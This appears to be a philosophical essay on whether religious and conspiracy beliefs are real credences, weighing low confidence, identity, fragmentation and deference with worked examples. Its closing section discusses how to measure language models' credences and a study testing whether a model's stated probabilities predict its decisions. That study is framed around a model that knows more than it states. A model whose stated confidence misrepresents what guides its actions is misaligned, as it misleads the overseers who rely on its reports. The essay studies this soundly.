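The theory is about people's attitudes, not whether their religion is true. As *The depth and limits of imaginative immersion in religious cognition* points out, the theory also allows that some people factually believe religious claims. The subject matter doesn't have to be religious either. A student who misreads a textbook may factually believe that Mao's policies caused no famine, while a committed Maoist holds the same claim as a religious credence. Van Leeuwen (2026) applies the idea to political arguments about climate change. He thinks they are so polarised partly because claims that people should settle by evidence have become markers of identity. On this view, the woman with the microchip theory may be using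 it to show that she isn't the sort of person the government can fool.

### Would a lower degree of belief look the same?

These marks describe how an attitude works, which lowering a credence doesn't change. Suppose the shopkeeper's credence in a flood falls from 0.9 to 0.3. She will take fewer precautions, but she will still respond to a new forecast and consider the flood when she parks her car, whether it is Sunday or Tuesday. She won't start to feel that moving the car is virtuous, or add details of her own to the forecast. If religious people do these things, their low confidence is not the reason. This is the best case for thinking that religious attitudes differ in kind from ordinary beliefs.

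But much of the evidence concerns things that religious people fail to do, and low confidence can explain many of these failures. Schwitzgebel makes this objection in his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*. People who pray for healing usually see a doctor as well. A member of the Vineyard said in a religious setting that a shock from a coffeemaker was a demonic attack, but also repaired the machine. Schwitzgebel accepts that such people aren't 100% confident in prayer or demons. But they could still have an ordinary factual belief at about 75% confidence, which would make a backup plan rational.

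The arithmetic supports him. Suppose an illness would do £1,000 of harm and a doctor could certainly cure it for £20. If a woman's credence that prayer alone will cure it is p, her expected loss from skipping the doctor is (1 − p) × £1,000. At a credence of 0.75 that is £250, so she should pay the £20. She should rely on prayer alone only if p is above 0.98.

The Vezo study has a similar explanation. Someone who is unsure about the ancestors may well say yes when thinking about a ritual and no when thinking about a corpse. Graham's respondents often changed their answers about the climate and vaccines too, and we can explain this without attributing strange conditional beliefs to them. Even an Itza' person who is certain that some people turn into animals can think it very unlikely that this particular pig was one of them.

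The research on cults is also less clear than it looks. Van Leeuwen says that people who left because the guru was immoral hadn't learned anything relevant to whether the doctrines were true. But the guru's character is relevant if his word was the main evidence for the doctrines, whereas the computer consultant's affair is not evidence about computers. Suppose a member has a credence of 0.6 that the guru is a true prophet, and then catches him in a lie that is three times as likely from a false prophet as from a true one. Her credence should fall to about 0.33.

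Martyrdom is harder to explain by low confidence. Van Leeuwen, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, points out that he would deny that leaves grow on plants if someone threatened to kill him, though he is certain that they do. Some religious people have chosen to die rather than deny their faith. If willingness to die for a claim depended on confidence in it, we would also expect some people to die for obvious facts, such as that leaves grow on plants.

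But martyrs may also believe that God will punish them for denying their faith, and nobody expects this punishment for denying a belief about leaves. Someone who is only fairly confident of the punishment could still have a strong reason to refuse to deny their faith. This is an example of Szocik's more general objection, in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, that religious and factual beliefs differ in content and not in attitude.

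### Confidence and identity

In his 2022 paper, Van Leeuwen accepts that low confidence is part of the explanation. He thinks many members of the Vineyard are like Johan, with low epistemic confidence in claims that are central to their identity. They try to hear God's voice in their own minds, but joke that what feels like the Holy Spirit may only be the burrito they had for lunch. They describe believing as a choice and as difficult. The member who was "sticking with it" without believing it is an extreme case.

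He expects confidence and identity to differ in these ways:

| | Epistemic confidence | Identity centrality |
|---|---|---|
| What produces it | Evidence | Social opportunity or a voluntary choice |
| What ends it | Contrary evidence | A clash of values with the group or its leaders |
| What people do because of it | Whatever best achieves their aims | Symbolic acts, and acts that build solidarity |

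This looks like the weak-belief explanation with identity added as a second factor. Low confidence explains why Vineyard members don't risk much on what they hear in prayer, and identity explains why they keep coming to church.

A defender of weak belief could accept both factors without adding a new kind of attitude, by treating identity as something people value. Suppose a church member has a credence of 0.3 that God speaks to her, and values a Sunday morning at £20 and belonging to the church at £30 a week. She should go to church whatever her credence. If she seemed to hear God telling her to stop taking her heart pills, she would need to be far more confident to obey, because she would be risking her life. So she goes every week and keeps taking the pills.

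This account doesn't fully cover the member who says "I don't believe it". People can commit to a claim without much confidence in it, as a barrister does when she takes her client's innocence as given in court but privately thinks he is probably guilty. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this acceptance in a context. "Sticking with it" sounds more like acceptance than like a credence of 0.3. If so, the member's attitude isn't belief, but it is a familiar attitude that we would need to recognise anyway.

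We might learn more from people who leave a church. If identity only gives people a reason to attend and say the creed, a member who falls out with the leaders over money should stop doing both, but her credence in God should stay about the same. If the attitude itself depends on identity, her conviction should disappear along with her loyalty. A researcher could test this by using prize tickets to measure members' credences before and after they leave.

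The psychologist Paul Harris and others have also found that children and adults are generally less confident in God and angels than in scientific entities such as germs and oxygen, even in countries as religious as the United States and Iran. Van Leeuwen suspects that the true gap is bigger, because some people may express confidence in God out of loyalty. The gap helps the weak-belief explanation, but people can be less sure of God than of germs and still be very sure of God. An ordinary churchgoer would have to doubt hell far more than that for his doubt to explain why he takes so few precautions against it.

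### Aliefs, non-doxastic theories and shmeliefs

Other philosophers have proposed attitudes that could take the place of belief. Tamar Gendler introduced the term "alief" for an automatic, habitual reaction that combines an image, a feeling and an urge to act. Visitors to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, but some tremble and want to get off. According to Gendler, they *alieve* they are in danger. This account could also apply to Juliet, who could believe in racial equality but have biased aliefs.

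Gendler's proposal leaves the professed belief intact and accounts for the behaviour that conflicts with it. It explains sudden reactions better than long inaction. The riverside householder who says flooding is a serious danger has had years to buy a barrier, and a momentary feeling of safety is unlikely to have stopped her all that time.

Ichino and Räikkä, in *Non-Doxastic Conspiracy Theories* (2020), argue that some conspiracy theories have many supporters who don't really believe them. ("Doxastic" means "to do with belief".) They reject the common assumption that supporters must think a theory true, likely, or at least as plausible as the official explanation. Their view overlaps with the low-confidence explanation more than the title suggests. The woman who gives the microchip theory a credence of 0.2, and the official account 0.8, considers the theory unlikely and less plausible than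 the official account. Ichino and Räikkä could count her as a supporter who doesn't believe the theory, while a defender of weak belief could say she believes it weakly, with a credence of 0.2.

Levy uses the word "shmelief" for an imagining that someone mistakes for a belief. A shmeliever who tells a pollster that the vaccine contains microchips is sincere, but she is wrong about whether she believes it. Levy doubts that shmeliefs explain much. He thinks many strange reports are insincere. In many other cases, he thinks, people believe what they say but can't act on it because they understand it too vaguely or depend too much on other people's understanding of it.

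A shmelief could be hard to tell from a very low credence, since both might lead someone to bet almost nothing on the claim. But someone can have a vivid, detailed shmelief without giving the claim any credence. Adding a surprising detail to a story makes it less probable, but often more fun to imagine. If someone gets keener on the microchip theory with each surprising detail, imagination is a better explanation than a credence of 0.2.

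### Religious and scientific beliefs held with equal confidence

If religious belief were just weaker belief, it should look like scientific belief when people hold both with equal confidence. Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo (2023), in *Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science*, studied 707 people from relatively religious American states. They asked 371 of them only what counts as a good reason to believe something. These people gave more weight to scripture, morality and gut feeling when thinking about religion than when thinking about science. Imagining themselves in a place of worship rather than a laboratory made a similar difference.

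Metz and colleagues tried to match beliefs for confidence, but only among the other 336 people. They showed 118 of them statements such as "Prayer works" and "The Moon causes tides", and picked one religious and one scientific statement that each person agreed with, strongly if possible. On seven-point scales, people rated the religious belief about 1.4 points higher than the scientific one for personal importance, and about 0.6 points lower for both openness to revision and objectivity. Objectivity here meant roughly whether people who disagreed were mistaken.

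The matching was rough, since only 51 of the 118 people agreed equally strongly with both statements. Metz and colleagues report that confidence didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of belief, but their results table shows that people were significantly more confident in the scientific beliefs, by about 0.7 points.

The matching worked better with the other 218 people, who chose the religious and scientific statements they believed most strongly. Among those who chose mainstream statements, confidence didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of belief, but people again saw their religious beliefs as more important and less objective. These people also chose a statement about a controversial scientific topic, and 41 picked one that contradicts the scientific consensus, such as that vaccines can cause autism. Those 41 were about as confident as people who accepted the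 consensus, but about 1.1 points less open to changing their minds, and they gave more weight to religious reasons. This supports Van Leeuwen's view that claims about science can also become identity markers, though 41 people is a small sample.

People can be equally confident of two claims and still differ in how easily evidence would change their minds. One question about openness was whether people would change their minds if all the experts disagreed with them. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.95 in each of two claims, that the Moon causes tides and that there is life after death. She might think scientists would be 100 times as likely to deny that the Moon causes tides if it were false as if it were true. Their denial should then lower her credence to 0.16. If she thinks experts on the afterlife would be only twice as likely to deny that it exists if that were so, her credence should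 fall only to 0.90. She should respond differently to the experts even though her attitude to the two claims could be the same.

The difference in importance is harder to explain by the available evidence, and it supports distinguishing confidence from identity. But people can care deeply about what they factually believe. A mother's belief that her son is innocent matters more to her than any belief about tides, and she will be slower to give it up. A mother who is only pretending that her son is innocent would be in a very different state.

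The study also didn't measure behaviour. At first, Metz and colleagues measured confidence partly by asking people whether they would stake their lives on the claim. They dropped this question because its answers didn't agree well with those to the direct question about confidence, and it seemed to measure other things too. Saying "I would stake my life on it" may express loyalty or the claim's importance as much as a high credence.

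### "Think" and "believe"

People's choice of words when they talk about belief offers another kind of evidence. Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen found that Americans tend to say that someone "thinks" George Washington was the first president but "believes" that Jesus turned water into wine. Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann, in *To Believe Is Not to Think*, tested the same idea in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, using the nearest local equivalents of the two words. In all five countries, people chose "believe" more often for religious claims than for ordinary facts, whether they had to pick one of the two words or could complete the sentence with any word they liked.

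In the most careful test, 328 people read pairs of stories that ended in the same sentence. In one pair, Kerry refuses aspirin because her medical school teaches that water cures headaches and aspirin doesn't, while Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer cures illness and medicine doesn't. Readers chose whether each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure. "Believe" was more common in the religious stories in every group except rural Ghanaians, who showed no significant difference. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that people who talk about spirits every day may regard them in a more matter-of-fact way.

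People probably don't choose "believe" to suggest that someone isn't sure. If they did, they should have used it more for obscure facts, such as that bronze contains more copper than tin, than for familiar ones, such as that Brazil is in South America, but they didn't. In the older studies of hedges, listeners also attached a higher probability to "believe" than to "think".

The participants' choice of verb doesn't show that religious people have a different attitude. The participants were describing imaginary characters, and they could have been responding to the characters' reasons. Koev suggested earlier that "believe" conveys high certainty that is subjective or short of evidence. Terry fits that description because she relies on her church's teaching, whereas Kerry relies on a medical school. The choice of verb could therefore reflect a difference in the grounds for belief rather than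 in the state of mind.

### Sundays, temples and the call to prayer

Studies of religious settings bear more directly on behaviour. Malhotra, who found the Sunday effect in charity auctions, sent some bidders a message asking them to keep bidding for the sake of charity. Religious people were more likely than others to respond on days when they went to worship, but not on other days, and the difference disappeared when the message appealed to competition instead. In a study by Xygalatas in Mauritius, people playing a money-sharing game were more cooperative in a Hindu temple than in a restaurant.

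In *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, Van Leeuwen describes an even shorter-lived effect. Duhaime offered Moroccan shopkeepers a choice between options that gave more or less to charity. While the call to prayer was audible, every shopkeeper chose the most generous option. In the 20 minutes after it ended, fewer than half did. Van Leeuwen also cites Edelman's finding that people in strongly Christian American states look at less pornography than other Americans on Sundays but more during the rest of the week.

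A steady credence explains these swings no better than it explained the Sunday bidding. Van Leeuwen proposes that the call to prayer switches on their religious credence, which fades once they return to business.

Levy replies that a belief affects behaviour only when people have it in mind. A driver who passes a bad crash may slow down for a few miles and then speed up again, but her belief that speeding is dangerous is an ordinary factual belief throughout. The call to prayer may likewise remind shopkeepers of something they believe all day. Van Leeuwen's definition allows for this, since he accepts that forgetting sometimes keeps people from acting on a factual belief.

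Levy argued in an earlier exchange that religious ideas are hard to think with, so people use them only where the context helps. Van Leeuwen compares this to a physicist who doesn't use the formula d = ½gt² to judge when a falling ball will land, because she can't do the calculation in time. He objects that "God is watching" is much easier to think with. Popular religious ideas spread largely because they are easy to grasp, and a god who sees everything is mostly like a person. He seems right, but the simpler point about reminders doesn't depend on religious ideas being difficult.

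The two explanations are hard to test against each other. If reminding shopkeepers on an ordinary afternoon that God is watching made them more generous, Levy could say the reminder had made their belief salient, and Van Leeuwen could say it had created a religious setting. Van Leeuwen compares the problem to opening a refrigerator to check whether the light is always on. Asking people about their faith tests their identity, which may be enough to activate the credence. He concludes that researchers must observe people who don't feel that their commitment is in question. This is good advice, but it also lets defenders of his theory dismiss any interview in which a believer seems consistent.

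### When believers pay the price

Boudry and Coyne, in *Disbelief in Belief* (2016), argue that the theory conflicts with much religiously motivated behaviour, and that the faithful generally believe what they profess. Sacrifices made outside any ritual support their argument. When Camping's followers turned down $500, they made an everyday decision about money as if the world were about to end.

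A parent who refuses a doctor for a seriously ill child and relies on prayer is even harder to explain. The woman with a £1,000 illness needed a credence above 0.98 to skip the doctor. With a child's life at stake, the credence would have to be even closer to 1, unless the parent had some other reason, such as a fear that seeing a doctor would offend God. Neither moderate confidence nor an attitude that guides behaviour only in church explains the refusal.

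Van Leeuwen calls the attitude of people like this an "extremist credence". It guides behaviour in every setting and shapes other thoughts, as a factual belief does, but doesn't respond to evidence. He says that people may only approach this state without fully reaching it. The category is useful as a description, but it lets the theory accommodate both a Christian who forgets God on Monday and one who thinks of nothing else. The theory would make a clear prediction only if we could tell in advance which people have which attitude.

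In practice, how a person responds to evidence distinguishes an extremist credence from a stubborn belief. Boudry and Coyne think that irrational beliefs in general are often immune to refutation. For example, a man may insist that his wife is faithful despite strong evidence that she isn't, and it would be strange to conclude that he is only pretending to himself.

### How sharp is the distinction?

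Van Leeuwen warns against taking the distinction between factual belief and religious credence too rigidly. He thinks attitudes tend to cluster around the two, with some in between. Schwitzgebel suspects that for large questions most attitudes fall in between. For example, a parent who believes their teenage daughter has a great eye for fashion may half choose to believe it, ignore some awkward outfits, and rely on the belief more in some situations than in others. If attitudes to religion are often like this, we should expect a continuous range of cases rather than two groups. Schwitzgebel also notes that Van Leeuwen gives no systematic evidence about how many religious people are make-believers and how many are true believers.

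Schwitzgebel's other objection concerns conflicts between religion and science. A person can rationally believe that the Earth is billions of years old while imagining that it is young. If religious credence were like imagining, people could accept the geology and keep the creed without strain. Schwitzgebel expects that most people do feel strain, and that they either reject the science or decide that the creation story is a myth, though some settle for being unsure. We would expect this if people divided their confidence between the two claims, since anyone who gives 0.7 to an old Earth has at most 0.3 left for a young one.

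Marcus Ross's scientific work shows that he treated the claims that the Earth is young and that it is old differently, but not which of them he believed. Ross, a creationist who held that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old, earned a doctorate in geoscience with a dissertation on marine reptiles that died out 65 million years ago. Van Leeuwen takes this as a clear example of a religious credence that didn't govern scientific thinking. But Ross could equally have believed that the Earth is young and merely assumed that it is old in order to write the dissertation.

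## The rival view that the belief is firm but does not reach action

Jack knows that his neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If a friend asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she lives in 23-H. But when he stands outside 23-H and wants to greet her through the door, he can't think of her name. Elga and Rayo (2019) use this example in *Fragmentation and information access* to show that someone can have a piece of information and be able to use it for one purpose but not another.

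Jack has no doubts about where Beatrice lives, so making him more confident wouldn't help. Some people who profess a belief but don't act on it may likewise be nearly certain of it. They may not see what it requires of them, may leave that for someone else to work out, or may rarely come across anything that reminds them of it. Or they may have a second, conflicting belief that guides what they do.

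If someone's belief is firm but doesn't reach action, a reminder or a clear instruction should get them to act without making them more confident. A reminder shouldn't have this effect on someone whose confidence is low. If a riverside householder hasn't bought a flood barrier because her credence in a flood is 0.1, reminding her of the river gives her no reason to buy one.

### Not seeing what follows

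Levy thinks that many sincere beliefs have too little content to guide much behaviour, because they have few connections with the person's other beliefs. Suppose a woman remembers only one thing about evolution from school, that life on Earth has a common ancestor. She may vote against a creationist candidate but see nothing wrong with the claim that a virus changed *in order to* get past a vaccine. Levy says that moral beliefs can be like this too. He believes that all people are equal but finds it hard to know exactly how to act on that.

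Shtulman (2006), in *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, gave a 30-question test to 42 high school and college students and three biologists. Of the students, 95% agreed that species have changed over time, and 69% agreed that natural selection best explains how they adapt. One question described woodpeckers with beaks about an inch long, whose only food lives about an inch and a half under the bark. Mutations are random, so a chick's beak is as likely to be shorter than its parents' as longer. Only 42% of participants gave this answer with the right reason, while 36% said the chick's beak would be longer because the birds need longer beaks.

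In another task, participants shaded drawings of moths to show how a species might have changed colour during the nineteenth century. About 22% drew something like a dark variety gradually becoming more common, while 47% made all the moths darken together.

Of the 45 participants, 11, including the three biologists, reasoned much as Darwin did. Another 19 mostly treated evolution as a change in the whole species at once, and 15 mixed the two ideas. The three groups agreed almost equally strongly that species have changed, with averages between 4.4 and 4.6 on a five-point scale. They differed more on whether natural selection explains adaptation, averaging 4.5, 3.6 and 3.7 respectively. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but a study of 45 people could easily have missed a real one.

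Low confidence can't have caused most of the mistakes, because Shtulman asked everyone to answer according to Darwin's theory whether or not they believed it. A creationist who understood the theory could have got full marks. However, some participants may not have had even the simple belief that Levy describes, that all life has a common ancestor. Only 38% said that humans share one with all nine living things on a list that included lemurs, bees and daffodils.

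The study also shows that some instructions are too general to help. Asking people to apply Darwin's theory didn't prevent their mistakes, because many didn't know what it implied. They needed someone to tell them, for example, that chicks don't grow longer beaks just because longer beaks would be useful.

The householder may also need specific advice. Suppose she is 90% sure of a flood, but it has never occurred to her that people can buy barriers for their own homes. Her neighbour knows about barriers but is only 10% sure of a flood. Both would lose £10,000 in a flood, which a barrier would prevent. At £1,500, a barrier is worth buying for anyone who is more than 15% sure of a flood, so she should buy one and her neighbour shouldn't. At £900, the threshold is 9%, so both should. A researcher could send leaflets advertising barriers at £1,500 to some streets and at £900 to others. Sales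 should rise on all these streets if most people are like her, but only where the price is £900 if most are like her neighbour. The researcher would also have to check that the leaflets hadn't made people think a flood was more likely.

Failing to see what follows from a belief can also explain behaviour that a steady credence rules out. For example, a shopkeeper who empties her cellar but leaves her car by the river may know that floods fill cellars without ever having thought about what they do to parked cars.

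This explanation works best for abstract or technical claims. Levy points out that an ordinary Catholic can do very little with the doctrine of the Trinity except call people heretics for denying it. But believers need little theology to see what to do about hell, since churches tell them plainly to repent.

### Leaving the implications to someone else

People often have beliefs with little content because they got those beliefs from someone who knows more. They may leave it to that person to say what the beliefs imply. Levy suggests that Catholics may rely on theologians to tell them what the Trinity means, and that people who fear 5G may rely on whoever warned them to explain the risks.

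Relying on experts is often sensible, even for people who have all the evidence. Levy's example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two doors that has nothing behind it, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is wrong two times in three, and whenever it is wrong the prize is behind the remaining door. Most people think that switching makes no difference. When Marilyn vos Savant explained the answer in *Parade* magazine, she received more than 10,000 letters ridiculing her, some from people with doctorates in mathematics. The letter writers had all the evidence they needed, but they would have done better to trust her than to rely on their own reasoning.

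Deference can also explain why people don't change their minds when they meet contrary evidence, which moderate credence has trouble explaining. Suppose a man takes economists' word that unemployment is low, and then a friend tells him she can't find a job. He needn't change his mind, because the economists' figures already include people like her. But he should change it if he learns that the economists made a mistake. Levy says he would immediately stop believing his doctor's diagnosis if he learned that the doctor had mixed up his X-rays with another patient's. Someone who believes a claim on trust should therefore respond much more to evidence about the source than to arguments about the claim.

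The deference account also predicts how people will act. Suppose the woman with the microchip theory relies on a broadcaster who tells listeners to refuse the vaccine but never mentions laboratories. She will refuse it, and may never think of having a vial tested. If the broadcaster then asks each listener for £50 to pay for a test, she should send the money without becoming any surer about the microchips. If she instead had a credence of 0.2 and judged the matter for herself, she should pay only if the test would be worth at least £250 to her supposing the theory is true.

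Levy accepts that deference doesn't explain every failure to act, and people often act on what they believe on trust. Patients take medicine because a doctor has told them they are ill. Harold Camping's followers learned the date of the Rapture from him, but they presumably worked out for themselves that the $500 researchers offered them would be no use afterwards.

Deference also fits the microchip theory poorly. Levy notes that the theory spread on social media, mostly through people who don't seem to be experts even to those who repeat their claims. He thinks it can be reasonable to trust prestigious people, because success is some evidence of accurate beliefs. But a woman who picked up the theory from dozens of strangers may have nobody to tell her what to do about it.

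### Evidence and reminders that are far away

Joseph Sommer's *In the Mind or in the World* argues that beliefs about politics and religion seem different from everyday beliefs because most of the evidence for them is out of reach. Looking out of the window shows whether it is raining, but not how the national economy is doing. People who see different parts of the evidence can keep disagreeing without having a special kind of belief.

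Sommer also uses "uncertainty absorption", an idea from the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon. People often pass on a conclusion without the evidence or reasoning behind it. For example, an engineer who is 70% sure that a river wall is weak might just tell the council that it is weak, and the council then tells residents the same. A resident who trusts the council could end up 95% sure without knowing of any evidence. Her belief would also be hard to refute, because she wouldn't know which reasons a critic had to answer.

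When the evidence for a belief is far away, reminders to act on it often are too. This fits the Sunday effect. It also suggests that people who can see the river from their kitchens should buy more flood barriers than people round the corner who can't, even if both groups face the same risk and are equally sure of a flood. If their decisions depended only on credence, cost and loss, both groups should buy barriers at the same rate.

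Levy also thinks that people may need reminders of beliefs they sincerely hold, because complex and counterintuitive ideas rarely guide people's thinking automatically. Even scientists don't always apply scientific ideas automatically when they have a lot on their minds. He says that if a belief had to guide our thinking automatically to count as a belief, we would believe only simple things.

A reminder can also change how confident someone is. The call to prayer made Moroccan shopkeepers more generous, but it could have strengthened their faith as well as bringing God to mind. Rowbottom gives the example of Antonio, who is surer of God when he feels wonder. To show that a reminder affects behaviour without changing confidence, a researcher would need to measure people's confidence with and without it.

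Levy thinks that distance explains only a small part of the difference between beliefs, partly because of the Monty Hall problem. The contestant has all the evidence, but most people should still trust an expert because they can't interpret the evidence well themselves. This is a good objection to distance as the main explanation of why people resist evidence, but it has little bearing on why they fail to act.

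Levy's point that many professed believers in Pizzagate lived near the restaurant bears more directly on inaction. Some of them also thought about the theory often, and a man who posts about the restaurant every day is reminding himself of it. Levy is right that distance can't explain why such a man does nothing. But he argues from examples and doesn't measure how often each cause leads to inaction, so we don't know how small a part distance plays.

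### A divided mind

Levy mentions research by Justin Barrett on Christians who say that God is everywhere and knows everything, but who often assume otherwise when they interpret stories about him. Levy suggests that a simpler, more intuitive picture of God competes with the one they learned in church.

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that people store their beliefs in many separate fragments, and that their surroundings largely determine which fragment they use. People usually resolve a contradiction they notice within a fragment, but they can hold contradictory beliefs in different fragments for years without noticing. When she is talking to neighbours by the river, the householder might believe there will be a flood, but when she is planning her spending at the kitchen table, she might believe there won't be one.

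Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence includes an experiment by Johnson and Seifert, who gave people a series of 13 messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the next said that there weren't. Ten minutes later, people answered questions such as what might have caused the toxic fumes. Of those who had seen the correction, 90% still referred to the paint or gas in at least one answer, although over 90% remembered the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that these people believed both the original report and the correction, and used one or the other depending on the question.

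But uncertainty could produce the same answers. A reader who had a credence of 0.2 that the correction was wrong, and no other explanation for the fumes, might offer burning paint as a best guess, much as the football panellist did in backing Tranmere.

Another of their examples is a study by Vul and Pashler, who asked people to guess figures such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was usually closer to the truth than either guess alone, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think people were using different fragments each time. But someone unsure of the figure who names a different plausible number each time could get the same benefit. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suspect the truth lies somewhere between complete fragmentation and a single, connected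 web of beliefs.

Elga and Rayo give an example that is harder to explain by uncertainty. A witness to a crime confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups. But when she works with a police artist, she confidently describes a fat face with no beard. As with Juliet, a credence of 0.5 doesn't fit, because the witness doesn't hesitate over either task. Saying that she believes both things isn't enough either, because another witness who believes both might do the reverse. To predict what she will do, we have to know which belief she uses for which task. The witness is imaginary, but Elga and Rayo also mention a real and common mismatch. Competent cyclists usually begin a right turn by steering left, but most would say that they steer right.

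In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) represent one person's mind with several sets of credences, each for a different kind of choice. This might apply to the householder, who needs a credence above 0.15 to buy the barrier at £1,500.

| Situation | Credence in a flood | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to neighbours by the river | 0.9 | Says that flooding is a serious danger |
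| Planning her spending at home | 0.05 | Doesn't buy a barrier |

A steady credence of 0.1 would also explain what she does in both situations. But a researcher could distinguish the two explanations with prize tickets like Graham's. Her choices between tickets should imply a credence of about 0.9 by the river and 0.05 at the kitchen table if her mind is divided, but about 0.1 in both places if her credence is steady.

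Rowbottom would say that the householder's credence changes as she moves between the two situations. Elga and Rayo object that this leaves out information the person already has. Jack can say where Beatrice lives as soon as someone mentions her name, so the information must already have been in his mind. The same applies to the householder if she becomes confident again whenever she returns to the river, without learning anything new.

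A reminder may affect a divided mind less predictably. Suppose the householder's sister looks over her accounts and says, "I thought you were worried about flooding." Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect people who have two conflicting fragments in mind at once to combine them and delete or set aside the weaker belief. The householder might then buy the barrier or stop telling people that flooding is a serious danger. Either way, her credence would change in one of the two situations. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe this part of their theory as speculative.

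A memory experiment by Hupbach and colleagues gives this view some indirect support. People memorised a list of everyday objects and later learned a second list. If the researchers reminded them of the first list before they learned the second, they later mistook many objects on the second list for ones on the first, but didn't make the opposite mistake. The reminder seems to have made the old memory easier to alter. But remembering which list an object was on is very different from remembering what you think about floods.

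Norby objects in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments doesn't refer to anything psychological. Like the shifting view, the theory could fit any behaviour if every surprising action were attributed to a new fragment. Elga and Rayo try to avoid this by requiring the situations to be broad enough to allow a fairly systematic description of what someone will do. "Planning her spending" is broad enough to be useful, since it lets us predict that she will also neglect flood insurance.

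Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who discusses fragmentation on his blog, recalls making a chess move without realising that it led to an easy checkmate. He knew the rules and could see the board, so he had all the information he needed but didn't put it together. He thinks fragmentation explains such mistakes better than some other theories, but that it is still a crude simplification.

### When the action is obvious and the belief is in mind

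None of these explanations easily accounts for people who know what to do and often think about it. Suppose a quote for a flood barrier has been on the householder's fridge for three years. She knows what the barrier is for and sees the quote every morning. If she also tells her family at breakfast that flooding is a serious danger, it is hard to see how she could fail to connect the danger with the barrier. Low confidence explains her inaction better, though she might also be putting off the purchase through weakness of will.

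Levy accepts this limit. He thinks it was obvious what a sincere believer in Pizzagate should do, so he instead attributes most of the inaction to insincerity and shmeliefs.

The churchgoer who says he believes in hell is a harder case. After ten years, he has heard about 500 Sunday sermons, many of which may have told him what to do. Their effect may wear off by Monday, but if he is nearly certain of hell while in church, he could commit himself before he leaves. For example, if he thinks God requires him to give to the poor, he could set up a monthly payment to a charity, which would continue even in weeks when he didn't think about God.

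A researcher could test this by offering churchgoers a form for regular donations, some straight after the Sunday service and others on a Wednesday. If the problem is that churchgoers forget, or have a separate set of beliefs for weekdays, many more should sign on Sunday. If hardly anyone signs even then, a firm belief that fades during the week can't be the explanation. A credence of 0.3 can't explain it either, provided they think giving would make them even slightly less likely to go to hell, because the loss would be so large.

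## Whether language models act on the probabilities they state

A researcher can ask a language model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. Because the model starts each conversation afresh, the probability it gave can't influence its decision, and she can repeat both conversations as often as she likes. She can't separate the two questions this way with a churchgoer, who may remember being asked how likely hell is when he later decides how to spend his money. However, it is less clear that a model has any confidence to measure than that a person does.

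### What a model's credence could be

A language model gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Scientists who test models often describe them as, say, 75% confident of an answer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that most of these scientists mean this literally, and think that models have credences, or degrees of belief, of the same kind as people's. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual methods would measure a model's credences correctly even if it had them.

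Keeling and Street consider how to measure a model's credence, or degree of confidence, in the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but its reply is sampled at random, so it might give a different number next time. Researchers can instead ask it 100 times whether the claim is true and count the answers. That count depends on the "temperature", a setting that makes the model's choice of words more or less predictable. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75 and "No" 0.25, which is odds of 3 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 9 to 1, so the model answers yes 90% of the time. Doubling it takes the square root of the odds, so the model answers yes about 63% of the time. The model's credence, if it has one, presumably stays the same. Keeling and Street suggest using the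 temperature at which developers trained the model, typically 1, but they know of no mechanism that would make the count match the credence even then.

A researcher with access to the model's output probabilities can also read off the probability of "Yes". This measures how likely the model is to produce that word, which is different from how likely it considers the claim to be true. "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, "probably" means something weaker, and a slight rewording of the question can change the figure.

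These doubts concern credence as an inner state that helps to cause behaviour, but belief could also be something less demanding. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from a definition by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. This view, called interpretationism, is close to Ramsey's idea that a degree of belief measures what someone would do. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider evidence from both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

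If a model states a probability of 0.9 but always acts as if it were 0.1, an interpretationist would say that its credence is about 0.1 and that it reports this credence inaccurately. We then need to know how well a model's stated probabilities predict its other behaviour.

### Two tests of a stated probability

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests of whether a model's stated probabilities could be the credences behind its decisions. Suppose the decisions are about patients. For each patient, the tests require the probability of disease that the model states (p), the action it chooses in a separate conversation (a), and whether the patient has the disease (θ = 1 if so, 0 if not), which the model never sees.

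In the sufficiency test, the action should carry no further information about the truth once we know the stated probability. In symbols,

a ⊥ θ | p,

which means that a is independent of θ given p. Imagine that a model states a probability of 0.3 for each of 200 patients, and that 60 of them do have the disease. In separate conversations, it recommends treatment for 100 of the 200. If 0.3 sums up everything the model has to go on, about 30 of the treated patients and 30 of the untreated ones should be ill. Suppose instead that 50 of the treated patients are ill and only 10 of the untreated ones. The model has told the two groups apart in its decisions but not in its numbers. In the words of Yamin and colleagues, such an agent must "know more than they say".

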